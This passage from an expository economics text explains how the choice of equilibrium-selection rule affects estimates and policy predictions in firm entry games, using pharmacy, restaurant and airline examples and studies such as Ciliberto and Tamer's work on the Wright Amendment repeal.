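The first two are the probabilities that both firms enter and that neither does. For the third, "firm 1 alone" is an equilibrium with probability $a_1(1-a_2+d)$ and "firm 2 alone" with probability $a_2(1-a_1+d)$. Both are equilibria with probability $d^2$, in which case a coin toss selects between them. The resulting $d^2/2$ terms cancel when we subtract one firm's probability of being alone from the other's.

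The solution is $a_1 \approx 0.85$, $a_2 \approx 0.73$ and $d \approx 0.39$. The analyst concludes that firm 1 earns 16 percent more than firm 2 when alone, although the firms are identical. The estimates fit the data perfectly, so a test of fit would not reveal the mistake.

If firm 1 wins a share $\lambda$ of disputed markets, the third equation becomes

$$(a_1-a_2)(1+d)+(2\lambda-1)\,d^2=0.16.$$

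An analyst who sets the selection term too low will overestimate the profit term, and one who sets it too high will underestimate it. If a coin toss settled disputes between identical firms but the analyst assumed that firm 1 always won, the estimates would be about 0.74 for firm 1 and 0.85 for firm 2.

The bias from a wrong rule depends on how often markets have more than one equilibrium. With a competition effect of 0.1, the probability of multiple equilibria would be only 0.01, so the choice of rule would hardly matter, as with Kmart and Wal-Mart.

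### The error in a policy prediction

Suppose a regulator bars firm 1 from all these markets. Firm 2 then enters whenever its cost is below 0.8, so 80 percent of markets have a pharmacy, but the analyst predicts 73 percent. Before the ban, 96 percent had one, so the true loss is 16 percentage points and the predicted loss is about 23.

If the regulator bars firm 2 instead, the true loss is again 16 points, but the analyst predicts 11. The analyst would therefore tell a regulator who had to exclude one of the firms that excluding firm 2 does half as much harm as excluding firm 1, when the harm is the same. Only one firm can enter after either ban, so the analyst needs no selection rule to make these predictions, and the whole error comes from the rule used in estimation.

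### Inequalities that hold under any rule

The analyst could instead use only what must be true whichever firm wins the disputed markets. Firm 1 is alone least often if it loses all of them and most often if it wins all of them, so

$$a_1(1-a_2+d)-d^2 \;\le\; \Pr(\text{firm 1 alone}) \;\le\; a_1(1-a_2+d).$$

The same holds for firm 2 with the subscripts swapped, and the equations for "both enter" and "neither enters" still apply. Ciliberto and Tamer credit Tamer's 2003 article with the insight that a two-player game with multiple equilibria yields such inequalities.

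At the true revenues, the limits for each firm are 32 and 48 percent. The true values therefore satisfy the inequalities, but barely, because firm 1 wins every dispute. The coin-toss estimates also satisfy them, and the range for firm 1 is then about 40 to 56 percent.

The inequalities rule out many other values. Suppose firm 1 earned 0.75 alone and firm 2 earned 0.84, with a competition effect of 0.39. These values would give the right probabilities for "both" and "neither", but firm 1 would be alone in at most 41 percent of markets, even if it were always the one to enter when either firm, but not both, could do so profitably.

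The values that remain are the identified set. If the competition effect is the same for both firms, these values form a curve. The true values are at one end, where each firm earns 0.80 alone, the competition effect is 0.40, and firm 1 must win every dispute. At the other end, firm 1 earns 0.88 alone, firm 2 earns 0.67 alone, the competition effect is 0.36, and firm 2 wins every dispute. The analyst would then predict that between 67 and 80 percent of markets have a pharmacy after firm 1 is barred, a range that includes the truth.

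### What dropping the rule costs in precision

That range is 13 percentage points wide. The coin toss gave a single number, but that number also depended on the assumption that competition hurts both firms equally. The table shows the predicted share of markets with a pharmacy after a ban on firm 1 under different assumptions; the true share is 0.80.

| Competition effect | Cost distribution | Selection rule | Prediction |
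|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both firms | Uniform | Fair coin | 0.73 |
| Same for both firms | Uniform | None | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Different for each firm | Uniform | Fair coin | 0.48 to 0.89 |
| Different for each firm | Uniform | None | 0.48 to 0.89 |
| Different for each firm | Unknown | None | 0.48 to 0.96 |

If the competition effects can differ between the firms, assuming that a coin toss selects the equilibrium doesn't narrow the range at all. At 0.48, firm 1's presence in the market doesn't affect firm 2's profit in the model, and at 0.89, firm 2's presence doesn't affect firm 1's. In both cases, no market has more than one equilibrium, so the data are equally consistent with any selection rule.

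The last row applies a result from *Bounds for Best Response Functions in Binary Games* (Kline and Tamer, 2010), which makes no assumption about the distribution of profits. Firm 2 entered 48 percent of markets and would still do so without a rival. In the 4 percent that neither firm entered, it could not make money even alone. In the other 48 percent, firm 1 was alone, and the data don't show whether firm 2 would have entered if firm 1 had stayed out. If firms may also randomise, the upper limit on the share of markets firm 2 would enter without a rival rises from 96 to 100 percent, because a market could then be empty by chance.

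A numerical example in *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (Koh 2022) produces equally wide ranges. The true effect of a rival is −0.5, but without a selection rule the data are consistent with anything from −0.94 to −0.01. Koh assumes that the analyst knows the probability of every outcome exactly, so none of this range is due to sampling error. The range is wide mainly because the model has four unknowns and the data provide only three independent probabilities. The missing selection rule can't be the main reason, because at the true parameter values it would affect the outcome in only about 1.5 percent of markets.

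### When the data still give a single answer

More variation in the data can solve this problem without a selection rule. Suppose a local tax adds 0.2 to firm 1's cost in some towns and does not affect firm 2's profit directly. Neither firm enters in 8 percent of the taxed towns, compared with 4 percent of the untaxed towns, and both enter in 8 percent of the taxed towns, compared with 16 percent of the untaxed towns.

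The share of towns with neither firm is the probability that firm 1 would not enter alone, multiplied by the corresponding probability for firm 2. This share is twice as large in the taxed towns, and firm 2's probability is the same in both groups, so firm 1's must have doubled. With uniform costs, the tax adds 0.2 to firm 1's probability, so it must have risen from 0.2 to 0.4. Firm 1 therefore earns 0.8 alone in the untaxed towns. The share with both firms halved, so the probability that firm 1 enters beside a rival must have fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, which means it earns 0.4 beside a rival in the untaxed towns. In those towns, firm 2 would stay out when alone with probability 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 and enter beside a rival with probability 0.16/0.4 = 0.4, so it also earns 0.8 alone and 0.4 beside a rival.

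The parameters are now point-identified, meaning only one set of values is consistent with the data. Neither share depends on who wins disputed markets, so the analyst has assumed nothing about selection. The analyst can also use the known revenues to work out that firm 1 won every dispute in the untaxed towns.

This calculation relies on uniform costs and a tax of known size. Ciliberto and Tamer, following Tamer, give a more general condition. Each firm needs a variable that affects only its own profit and varies so widely that at extreme values the firm's decision is certain, as in the earlier example of towns that one firm almost never enters. Bontemps and Kumar caution that estimates relying on such extremes may need non-standard statistical methods. Variables with less range still shrink the identified set.

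### What makes an identified set sharp

An identified set is sharp if every parameter value in it could have produced the data under some selection rule. Researchers sometimes use a larger set, called an outer set, because it is easier to compute. An outer set still contains the true parameter value, but also values that the data could have ruled out.

With two competing firms, the inequalities above already give the sharp set. With more firms, checking one outcome at a time may not be enough. Suppose that, at some parameter values, a model of three pharmacy chains makes these predictions:

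- In 20 percent of towns, either chain 1 or chain 2 opens alone.
- In another 20 percent, chain 3 opens and either chain 1 or chain 2 joins it.
- In the remaining 60 percent, no chain opens.

In the data, chain 1 is alone in 15 percent of towns and chain 2 is alone in another 15 percent. Chains 1 and 3 are together in 5 percent, and chains 2 and 3 in another 5 percent. With these parameter values, the model allows each of these four outcomes to have any probability from 0 to 20 percent, so all four pass when checked separately. But the model also limits the combined probability that chain 1 or chain 2 is alone to 20 percent, and in the data it is 30 percent. No selection rule could produce these data with these parameter values, so the sharp set excludes them, while an outer set based on separate checks keeps them.

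In 2011, Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari developed a general method for finding sharp sets. As Botosaru, Loh and Muris (2026) describe it in *An Adversarial Approach to Identification, Computation, and Inference in Models*, the method checks whether the model, at given parameter values, could generate the observed outcome probabilities under some selection rule. If it could, those parameter values belong to the sharp set.

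In the pharmacy example, the possible probabilities form a line, with firm 1 winning every dispute at one end and firm 2 winning every dispute at the other. With more firms, the probabilities form a many-sided solid, and Bontemps and Kumar show that each corner corresponds to a fixed order of priority among the outcomes in disputed markets. Each side of the solid corresponds to an inequality to check. Even when profits depend only on the number of rivals, there are 16 inequalities with three firms and more than a million with six. Bontemps and Kumar reduce the work by finding the most relevant corner and testing only the sides that meet there.

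### Six types of airline in 2,742 markets

Ciliberto and Tamer were the first to use such bounds to estimate an entry game with complete information. Their data come from a US survey of airline tickets in the second quarter of 2001. They define a market as a trip between two airports in the 100 largest metropolitan areas, in either direction and with or without a change of plane. Seven percent of these markets had no airline serving them, and 31 percent had only one.

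The model has six players. American, Delta, United and Southwest each count as one. America West, Continental, Northwest and USAir together form a "medium" airline, and the small low-cost carriers together form the sixth player. Each player either serves a market or doesn't, so a market has 64 possible outcomes.

An airline's profit depends on market features, such as population, income and distance, and on two features of the airline. The first is its airport presence, the share of routes from the two airports that it already serves. The second, a proxy for its fixed cost, is how much longer the trip would be through its nearest hub than on a direct flight. A long detour for Delta should affect American's profit only by keeping Delta out, so this variable plays the same role as the tax on firm 1.

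### How the airline estimator works

The estimation has three steps:

1. Group markets with similar features and record how often each of the 64 outcomes occurs in each group.
2. For given parameter values, simulate the unobserved part of each airline's profit many times and find all the pure equilibria in each simulation. The share of simulations in which an outcome is the only equilibrium is its lower bound, $H_1$. The share in which it is an equilibrium at all, alone or with others, is its upper bound, $H_2$.
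3. Search for parameter values that bring the observed frequencies $P$ as close as possible to the range between the bounds.

The distance that the computer minimises is

$$Q(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n}\Big[\big\|(P(X_m)-H_1(X_m,\theta))_-\big\|+\big\|(P(X_m)-H_2(X_m,\theta))_+\big\|\Big],$$

where $\theta$ contains the parameters and $X_m$ the features of market $m$. The first part measures how far frequencies fall below their lower bounds and the second how far they exceed their upper bounds. For the pharmacy revenues of 0.75 and 0.84 that the data ruled out, firm 1 is alone 0.066 too often and firm 2 is alone 0.066 too rarely, so the distance is about 0.13. It is zero everywhere in the set defined by these bounds. Since the method checks each outcome separately, this can be an outer set.

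Because of sampling error, the distance may not be exactly zero even at the true parameters. Ciliberto and Tamer therefore keep all parameter values whose distance is close enough to the minimum, choosing the cutoff by repeating the calculation on subsamples of the data. The resulting confidence region contains the true parameters with at least 95 percent probability. They report the lowest and highest value of each parameter in the region, so the intervals reflect both sampling error and the lack of a selection rule.

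### How much do airlines differ?

The table shows how much an airline's entry reduces its rivals' profits in a version where each airline can have a different effect.

| Airline that enters | Effect on rivals' profits |
|---|---|
| American | −10.9 to −8.8 |
| Delta | −10.0 to −8.6 |
| United | −10.1 to −4.9 |
| Medium airlines | −11.5 to −9.4 |
| Southwest | −12.9 to −11.0 |
| Small low-cost carriers | −19.6 to −14.6 |

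Small low-cost carriers clearly hurt their rivals most. The other differences are smaller and depend on the version of the model. When an airline's effect on rivals can also vary with its airport presence, Southwest has a smaller fixed effect than American, but its effect grows faster with presence.

Ciliberto and Tamer also estimated a version closer to Berry's, in which every airline has the same effect on every other. The estimated effect of distance on profit is between 4.4 and 7.0 in that version, but between 0.1 and 1.0 when the airlines' effects on each other can differ. An assumption that makes the number of entrants unique can therefore distort estimates that seem to have little to do with competition.

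In their simulations, the version with different effects has equilibria with different numbers of airlines in 52 percent of markets and with different sets of airlines in 95 percent. For Kmart and Wal-Mart, the two extreme equilibria differed in fewer than 2 percent of counties. Although the two measures are not the same, the gap is so large that a selection rule would probably matter much more for airlines.

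One possible reason the intervals are narrow despite the many equilibria is that the model doesn't fit the data very well. The observed outcome is among the predicted equilibria in only about a third of markets. If no parameter values satisfy all the inequalities, the method keeps those that come closest. There may be few of these, which would make the intervals narrow even though the model is wrong.

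Researchers could in principle use the bounds to test a selection rule, by checking whether its estimates lie inside the confidence region. In a 2004 version of the study, Ciliberto and Tamer reported that a rule picking the equilibrium with the largest total profit was consistent with the data. The published article leaves such tests for future work, because they first require a way to deal with a model that may be misspecified.

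### The repeal of the Wright Amendment

The Wright Amendment was a 1979 law that protected the new Dallas/Fort Worth airport by restricting flights from the older Dallas Love Field. By 2001, airlines could fly from Love Field only to airports in Texas and seven other states. A 2006 law allowed connecting flights to other states immediately and scheduled the full repeal for 2014.

Ciliberto and Tamer used their 2001 estimates to predict how repeal would affect 93 markets from Love Field, simulating them with and without the restriction. The table shows the changes in probability under three versions of the model. In one, unobserved profits can be correlated across airlines, and in another they are independent. The third leaves out airport presence because airlines might reorganise their networks after the repeal.

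| | Correlated profits | Independent profits | No airport presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No airline serves the market | −0.64 | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Southwest | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| American | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Delta | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Small low-cost carriers | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

The first row is the most reliable. When an airline's entry can only lower its rivals' profits, a market has no service only if no airline could make money there even alone, so the probability of no service doesn't depend on the selection rule. In the version with correlated profits, about 59 of the 93 markets would gain service. This predicted share varies only from 0.62 to 0.65 across the parameter values in the confidence region.

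Each of the other rows gives the largest increase in the upper bound for any single combination of airlines that includes the one named. Ciliberto and Tamer write that Southwest could serve as many as 47 percent of the new markets, but that figure covers only one such combination. It is neither a forecast of Southwest's entry nor a strict limit on it.

These rows also vary more than the article suggests. Ciliberto and Tamer describe the results with correlated and independent profits as very similar except for the low-cost carriers, but the figure falls from 0.47 to 0.27 for Southwest and from 0.46 to 0.30 for American.

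Ciliberto and Tamer worried that such large predicted increases might be overestimates, so they checked Southwest's website. They found that since the partial repeal, the airline had begun offering one-stop or connecting trips from Love Field to 43 cities outside the old area. Connecting trips count as service in their data, so this supports the prediction that many more markets would have service, but it doesn't test the predicted mix of airlines. They also say the predictions apply only to the short run, because the model takes each airline's network as given.

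### From weeks of computing to seconds

The airline method is slow because it solves all the simulated games again for each parameter value it tries. Koh cites a later study of exporters in which the same method took a week.

Koh's faster approach assumes that different firms' unobserved profits are independent, so the probability that an outcome is an equilibrium is a simple product. In the pharmacy example, "firm 1 alone" is an equilibrium if firm 1's cost is below 0.8 and firm 2's is above 0.4, so the probability of that outcome is at most 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Koh also assumes a distribution that gives each term a logit formula, which makes the terms easy to calculate without simulation.

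For the sharp set, Koh builds on a 2011 result by Galichon and Henry. The observed probability of any group of outcomes must not exceed the probability that at least one outcome in the group is an equilibrium. This test would have detected the problem with the three pharmacy chains. For two competing firms, only five groups need to be checked. At the true revenues in the pharmacy example, the upper limits are 0.04 for neither firm entering, 0.16 for both entering, 0.48 for each firm entering alone, and 0.80 for exactly one firm entering, whichever it is.

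With four firms, there are 65,534 groups of outcomes to check for each type of market, but many are redundant, and Koh shows how to remove those without solving the game. Another option is to check only single outcomes, which gives an outer set. In the example with a true effect of −0.5, this widens the range only slightly, to between −0.945 and −0.005. But Koh notes other researchers' warning that different outer sets can contradict each other when the model is wrong.

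Koh also replaces the search over a grid of parameter values with standard optimisation methods. With 1,000 types of market and two firms, computing the sharp set's ranges for all four parameters took 7.5 seconds on a laptop. Koh estimates by extrapolation that the Ciliberto and Tamer method would take 38 million seconds, or more than a year, with 100,000 trial parameter values and 10,000 simulations for each. Fewer of either would reduce the time. Koh re-estimated two published models in less than five minutes each, with results broadly similar to the originals.

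Koh's method gains speed by giving up some generality. It can include an unobserved influence that all firms in a market share, but the remaining shocks must be independent. Ciliberto and Tamer allowed a separate correlation for each pair of airlines, although their estimates of these correlations were imprecise.

### Between a full rule and none

Botosaru and colleagues treat the choice of equilibrium as a hidden variable, like the firms' costs. The outcome probabilities are then linear in the joint distribution of the hidden variables, so they can use linear programming, a fast and well-understood method, to check whether any selection rule fits the data at given parameter values.

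Their measure of misfit is

$$T(\theta)=\sup_{0\le\phi\le1}\;\inf_{\gamma\in\Gamma_\theta}\big(E_{\text{data}}[\phi]-E_{\gamma}[\phi]\big).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a joint distribution of the hidden variables, including the choice of equilibrium, and $\Gamma_\theta$ is the set of all such distributions that the model allows. The function $\phi$ gives each outcome a weight between 0 and 1, and the formula uses the weights that best separate the data from everything the model can produce. For the pharmacy revenues of 0.75 and 0.84, the best choice is a weight of 1 on "firm 1 alone" and 0 on everything else. That outcome has probability 0.48 in the data and at most 0.414 under the model, so $T$ is about 0.066. In the two-player entry game, $T$ is zero exactly on the sharp set that Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari had found.

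The new method gives the same answer for that game but makes it easy to add partial information about selection. An analyst may not know how often firm 1 wins disputed markets but may be confident that it wins at least half of them, perhaps because it has been in the region longer. This restriction is linear, so the program can include it. In the pharmacy example with a common competition effect, it narrows the predicted share of markets with a pharmacy after a ban on firm 1 from 67–80 percent to 73–80 percent. If the analyst is wrong about firm 1's advantage, the narrower range may exclude the true share.

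## Does the selection rule survive a policy change?

Data on past entry can at best show how firms settled on an equilibrium under past conditions. To predict the effect of a subsidy, an economist must also assume something about which equilibrium firms will play once the subsidy exists. The usual assumption is invariance of selection: the selection rule in the data still holds after the policy change. This assumption has at least three possible meanings, and the predictions depend on which one the economist uses.

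### Three kinds of invariance

Suppose there are 1,000 towns where pharmacy 1 has a cost of 0.60 and pharmacy 2 has a cost of 0.65. As before, each earns 0.8 alone and 0.4 beside its rival, so either could be the only entrant. The government then gives pharmacy 2 a subsidy of 0.1, which lowers its net cost to 0.55. Either firm could still be the only entrant, and the prediction depends on what stays the same:

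- The same named rule: if the firms always play the equilibrium with the highest joint profit, pharmacy 1 serves all 1,000 towns before the subsidy and pharmacy 2 serves all of them afterwards.
- The same probability: if a fair coin decides, each pharmacy serves about 500 towns both before and after. But if the subsidy leads to a new toss in every town, about 500 towns change hands.
- The same equilibrium in each market: whichever pharmacy was in a town stays there, so no town changes hands.

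Most of the studies described so far keep a named rule or an estimated formula after the policy change. Keeping the same equilibrium in each market instead seems more natural when firms are already established and expect each other to stay. But this doesn't give a complete prediction, because a policy can eliminate the equilibrium a market was in or create several where there was only one. In the examples below, keeping the same equilibrium means that firms keep the old pattern of entry wherever it is still an equilibrium.

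### A subsidy for competing firms

Now suppose the pharmacies' costs are again uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the government pays 0.1 to every entrant. A firm then earns 0.9 alone and 0.5 beside a rival. A firm with a cost below 0.5 enters whatever its rival does, and one with a cost above 0.9 never enters. The probability that both enter rises from 0.16 to 0.25, the probability that neither enters falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and the probability that exactly one enters falls from 0.80 to 0.74. The expected number of entrants therefore rises from 1.12 to 1.24, whichever pure equilibrium the firms play in disputed markets.

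The effect on firm 1 depends on who wins those markets. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that firm 1 wins a disputed market before the subsidy, and $\lambda'$ the probability afterwards. Disputes have probability 0.16 in both cases, so

$$\Pr(\text{firm 1 present}) = 0.48 + 0.16\,\lambda \ \text{ before}, \qquad 0.54 + 0.16\,\lambda' \ \text{ after}.$$

If $\lambda' = \lambda$, firm 1's chance of being present rises by 0.06. If neither probability is known, the change could be anything from −0.10 to +0.22, so the economist can't tell whether the subsidy brings firm 1 into more markets. The change is −0.10 if firm 1 goes from winning every dispute to losing every one, and +0.22 if the reverse happens.

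The subsidy also changes which markets are in dispute. Both costs had to be between 0.4 and 0.8 before, and now they have to be between 0.5 and 0.9. Almost half of the disputed markets are therefore new, and the old data contain no disputes at those costs. Suppose firm 1 had won every dispute. Under a rule that always favours firm 1, its chance of being present rises from 0.64 to 0.70. If each market keeps its old equilibrium where possible, it rises only to 0.66 or 0.67, because firm 2 was already alone in some of the newly disputed markets and stays there. (The exact figure depends on who enters the 1 percent of markets where both costs are between 0.8 and 0.9, which were empty before.)

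### The same subsidy for complementary firms

The restaurants earn 0.3 alone and 0.7 each if both enter, so the subsidy raises these figures to 0.4 and 0.8. Let $q$ and $q'$ be the probabilities of the Pareto-best equilibrium before and after the subsidy, when there is more than one equilibrium. The expected number of entrants is

$$0.84 + 0.32\,q \ \text{ before}, \qquad 1.12 + 0.32\,q' \ \text{ after}.$$

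If the selection probability stays fixed, the subsidy adds 0.28 entrants. If it may change, the effect is between −0.04 and +0.60. The lower figure arises if every market was in the Pareto-best equilibrium before the subsidy and moves to the Pareto-worst one afterwards, because that switch would more than cancel the subsidy's direct benefit.

The subsidy's predicted effect again depends on whether each market keeps the same equilibrium or the same selection rule. Suppose both restaurants have costs of 0.75. Neither enters without the subsidy, but with it, "both enter" becomes an equilibrium alongside "neither enters". Both enter as soon as the subsidy begins if the market follows the Pareto-best rule, but they stay out if it keeps its old equilibrium. When all markets start in the Pareto-best equilibrium, the subsidy adds 0.28 entrants if they keep following that rule and only 0.14 if they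 keep their old equilibria.

The table compares the subsidy's effects in the two games. Ranges cover every possible combination of selection probabilities before and after the subsidy.

| Change in | Competing, fixed probability | Competing, any selection | Complementary, fixed probability | Complementary, any selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected entrants | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.28 | −0.04 to +0.60 |
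| Probability that neither enters | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.13 | −0.29 to +0.03 |
| Probability that exactly one enters | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Probability that firm 1 is present | +0.06 | −0.10 to +0.22 | +0.14 | −0.02 to +0.30 |

With or without the subsidy, equilibrium selection affects which of two competing firms serves a market, but not how many firms do. For two complementary firms, it affects how many enter. These results assume pure-strategy equilibria.

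### When the rule decides the policy's value

Some policies are meant to change the equilibrium. Suppose neither restaurant is open, and each would pay costs of 0.6 a year to operate. The government offers one of them slightly more than 0.3 for one year. That restaurant can now cover its costs even alone, so it opens, and the other then opens because it will make 0.1. Both can stay open when the subsidy ends. One payment of just over 0.3 has raised their combined profit by 0.2 a year for as long as conditions stay the same.

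Under the Pareto-best rule, the subsidy doesn't produce this benefit, because both restaurants would have been open without it. Under the Pareto-worst rule, both restaurants open during the subsidy but close when it ends, because "neither enters" is an equilibrium again. More generally, any rule that depends only on current costs and revenues gives the same prediction after a temporary subsidy as before it. The 2003 model of electronic payments among banks has the same limitation, since each network stays in its best or worst equilibrium throughout. In these examples, a temporary policy can have a lasting effect only if the equilibrium depends on what firms did in the past.

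A guarantee can work without being paid out. Dybvig and Spatt (1983) argue in *Adoption externalities as public goods* that governments may have a role in adoption games because one equilibrium is Pareto-best. Park (2003), in *A Simple Inducement Scheme to Overcome Adoption Externalities*, describes their scheme as insurance against too few others adopting. In the restaurant example, the government could promise 0.35 to any restaurant that opens alone. A restaurant would then earn 0.05 if it opened alone and 0.1 if both opened, so both would open and the government would pay nothing. Under the Pareto-best rule, however, the promise would appear to have no effect.

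The government has to know enough about costs to design such a guarantee. Park points out that if people's preferences are private and random, low adoption can occur by chance, so the government will sometimes have to pay. For example, suppose each restaurant's cost has an 80 percent chance of being between 0.55 and 0.60 and is otherwise above 0.70, and only the restaurant knows its own cost. The guarantee would still bring in every low-cost restaurant, but in 32 percent of markets only one of the two would have a low cost, and the government would owe that restaurant 0.35.

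Park's alternative charges every adopter a fixed fee and gives a fixed prize to one adopter at random, or splits it among them. Each adopter's expected share of the prize is largest when few others adopt, which is when the adopter most needs support. In the example, a fee of 0.6 and a prize of 1 would make opening worthwhile for every low-cost restaurant, whatever it expected the other to do. The government would collect an average of 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 in fees per market. It would also pay out an average of 0.96 in prizes, because at least one restaurant would open in 96 percent of markets. Park proves that such a scheme can always secure the equilibrium with the most adoption at no expected cost, at least among equilibria in which everyone follows the same strategy.

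### Have real policies changed the equilibrium?

Evidence from India shows that a temporary shock can have lasting effects. In November 2016, the government cancelled banknotes that made up 86.4 percent of the cash in circulation, and cash remained scarce until shortly after January 2017. *Shocks and Technology Adoption* (Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti, 2023) studies shops' use of a mobile payment app that required only a bank account and a phone. The number of shops on the app rose sharply and did not fall back when cash returned.

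A shop that had already set up the app had little reason to remove it, so this alone doesn't show that the equilibrium changed. But in districts with a more severe cash shortage, more new shops also joined each month even after the shortage ended, as one would expect if each shop's decision made the app more useful to others. Crouzet and colleagues also consider whether shops were learning about the app from one another, but they find more support for network effects. In their estimated model, adoption would have been about 45 percent lower if shops' decisions had not been complementary.

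The shock had less effect in districts farther from cities where the app was already popular. Crouzet and colleagues warn that a very brief intervention may have no lasting effect where adoption is low. In their simulations, a cash shortage about half as severe at first but twice as persistent would have led to about 20 percent more long-run adoption, with smaller differences between districts. A model with a fixed selection rule could not have predicted this effect of a temporary policy's length.

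*Can Industrial Policy Overcome Coordination Failures?* (Garg, 2025) measures changes in selection more directly. It studies industrial zones in India, where the government provides land and infrastructure for factories. A zone could raise employment by lowering firms' costs or by leading each firm to expect others to come. To separate these effects, Garg estimates how much activity in one place or sector benefits others, infers each place's underlying advantages, and computes every equilibrium that those advantages allow.

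The comparison also requires a definition of "the same equilibrium" when the policy changes the underlying conditions. Garg treats two equilibria as the same type if gradual changes in conditions can turn one into the other without a sudden jump in outcomes. About 80 percent of regions were in a low-industry equilibrium, and 17 percent of those could have supported a high-industry one. Among regions where both were possible, those that received a zone were 38 percent more likely to move to the high-industry equilibrium over the next ten years.

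Industrial employment rose by about 60 percent over 15 years in places that received a zone, and Garg attributes about a third of the increase to the change of equilibrium. An economist who assumed that every region kept its type would have predicted only about two thirds of the effect. These figures depend on the model's estimates of spillovers and underlying advantages, and the regions contain many firms instead of two or three. Still, the figures are good evidence against assuming that the selection rule stays the same under a policy designed to change expectations.

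### When can past data predict the new equilibrium?

If selection is invariant in the right sense, an economist may not need to estimate the game. Suppose some towns already subsidise pharmacies by 0.1 and are otherwise similar to the rest. If firm 1 is present in 70 percent of the subsidised towns and 64 percent of the others, the simplest prediction is that extending the subsidy to the other towns would raise the firm's presence there by 6 percentage points. Labour economists often make such predictions, using what they call decomposition methods. Canen and Song (2026), in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, prove when these methods also work for games.

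Their invariance condition compares markets in the same payoff state, $w$, which includes everything that affects profits, whether or not the economist observes it. Let $\mathcal{E}(w)$ be the set of equilibrium outcomes in that state before the policy and $e(\cdot \mid w)$ the probability of each, and let the subscript $f$ mark the same things after the policy. The condition is

$$e(\cdot \mid w) = e_f(\cdot \mid w) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \mathcal{E}(w) = \mathcal{E}_f(w).$$

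In the example, a newly subsidised town must settle disputes in the same way as an already subsidised town with the same costs, but subsidised and unsubsidised towns may settle them differently. If firm 1 won every dispute in unsubsidised towns and lost every one in subsidised towns, it would be present in 64 percent of the first group and 54 percent of the second. The method would then correctly predict a fall of 10 percentage points. Canen and Song contrast this with a condition from Aguirregabiria and Mira, under which selection may depend only on the payoffs. That condition would require a subsidised town with costs of 0.7 to settle disputes in the same way as an unsubsidised town with costs of 0.6.

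The prediction is exact under three further conditions:

- The policy changes only something that all the firms can observe. Otherwise it could also change what they believe about one another.
- The policy moves markets only to conditions that already occur somewhere in the data.
- The characteristics that the policy changes are unrelated to the hidden part of profits, at least after allowing for other observed characteristics.

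If some markets move outside the range of the data, Canen and Song give bounds instead of a single prediction. The firm's probability of entry in those markets could be anything from zero to one, so if 20 percent of markets are outside the range, the bounds are 20 percentage points apart. The method doesn't cover mergers or policies that remove an option from a firm, such as the ban on one pharmacy considered earlier.

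Canen and Song note that many common selection rules meet the invariance condition, including the Pareto-best rule, the rule that favours one firm, and estimated rules that stay fixed. They say the same of the assumption that firms play the same equilibrium before and after the policy change. In their model, an equilibrium specifies an outcome for every possible payoff state, so the firms in a market can change even when the equilibrium doesn't. If each market had to keep its current firms, a newly subsidised town could differ from an identical town that had always had the subsidy, and the condition would generally fail.

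They consider the condition reasonable for small policy changes, such as the 10 percent increase in market size that Jia simulated. This seems right when a policy only changes profits, but even a small change could alter firms' expectations, as a guarantee does.

Canen and Song also simulate a two-firm game in which invariance fails. A fair coin settles disputes before the policy, and firm 1 wins all of them afterwards. The true outcome can then fall outside the bounds, especially if the policy is small, because the bounds are then narrow. The errors stay below 0.03 when the rule changes only mildly and disputes are rare. In the pharmacy example, where disputes are more common, switching from a coin toss to firm 1 always winning would cause an error of 0.08.

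### A test on airline entry

Canen and Song applied the method to the repeal of the Wright Amendment at Dallas Love Field, which Ciliberto and Tamer had studied with bounds. Most markets in the 2001 data were not subject to the law, so Canen and Song could observe how airlines behaved without its restrictions. They used those data to predict entry in 81 Love Field markets, then compared the predictions with actual entry in 2015, the year after the repeal. They made one set of predictions with a linear regression and another with a method that doesn't assume a particular formula.

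| Change in probability of entry | Linear prediction | Flexible prediction | Ciliberto and Tamer's maximum | Actual change by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| Delta | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Southwest | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| United | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The predictions for Southwest and United are close, as is the linear prediction for American. The flexible prediction for American is too high by 0.17, with a standard error of only 0.04. Both methods missed most of Delta's expansion. Canen and Song suggest that Delta changed after acquiring Northwest, or that the error comes from how markets are defined. Delta flies from Love Field only to Atlanta, but each connecting trip from there counts as a separate market.

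Ciliberto and Tamer's figures are harder to compare with what happened. Canen and Song treat them as the largest possible increase in each airline's entry and conclude that the implied range, from zero to about 50 percent for American, is too wide to be useful. But each figure covers only one combination of airlines, so it isn't a strict limit on an airline's increase in entry.

The comparison can't show whether the selection rule stayed the same. The industry changed in many ways between 2001 and 2015, and the agreement to repeal the law also reduced the number of gates at Love Field. Having fewer gates may have kept some airlines out of markets where they could have made money, an effect that could not have been seen in the 2001 data. The predictions also rely on other markets being a good guide to Love Field. Canen and Song dropped market size and a Dallas indicator from the regression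 because they overlapped too much with other variables, so they had to assume that neither factor made a difference once the remaining variables were taken into account.

### Firms that can enter and leave over time

In the models so far, each firm decides only once. Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, study two firms that can repeatedly enter or leave a market. Their chances to do so come at random times, almost never at the same moment. A firm pays a cost to enter, recovers some of it on leaving, and earns less while its rival is present. Each decision also depends on a random factor that only the firm making it can see. An equilibrium is a pair of plans, each always the best response to the other, that depend only on which firms are currently in the market.

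Blevins and Jeong searched for equilibria at 100 million combinations of profits, costs, discount rates and decision frequencies, starting from at least 5,000 points for each. They found one equilibrium in 96.69 percent of cases and three in 3.30 percent. Fewer than 2,000 cases had five or seven. These percentages don't show how common multiple equilibria are in real markets, because the search deliberately covered a wide range of conditions. There was more than one equilibrium in 16 percent of the cases where one firm could make money but two could not, the yearly discount rate was at most 5 percent, and each firm could reconsider at least once every ten years on average.

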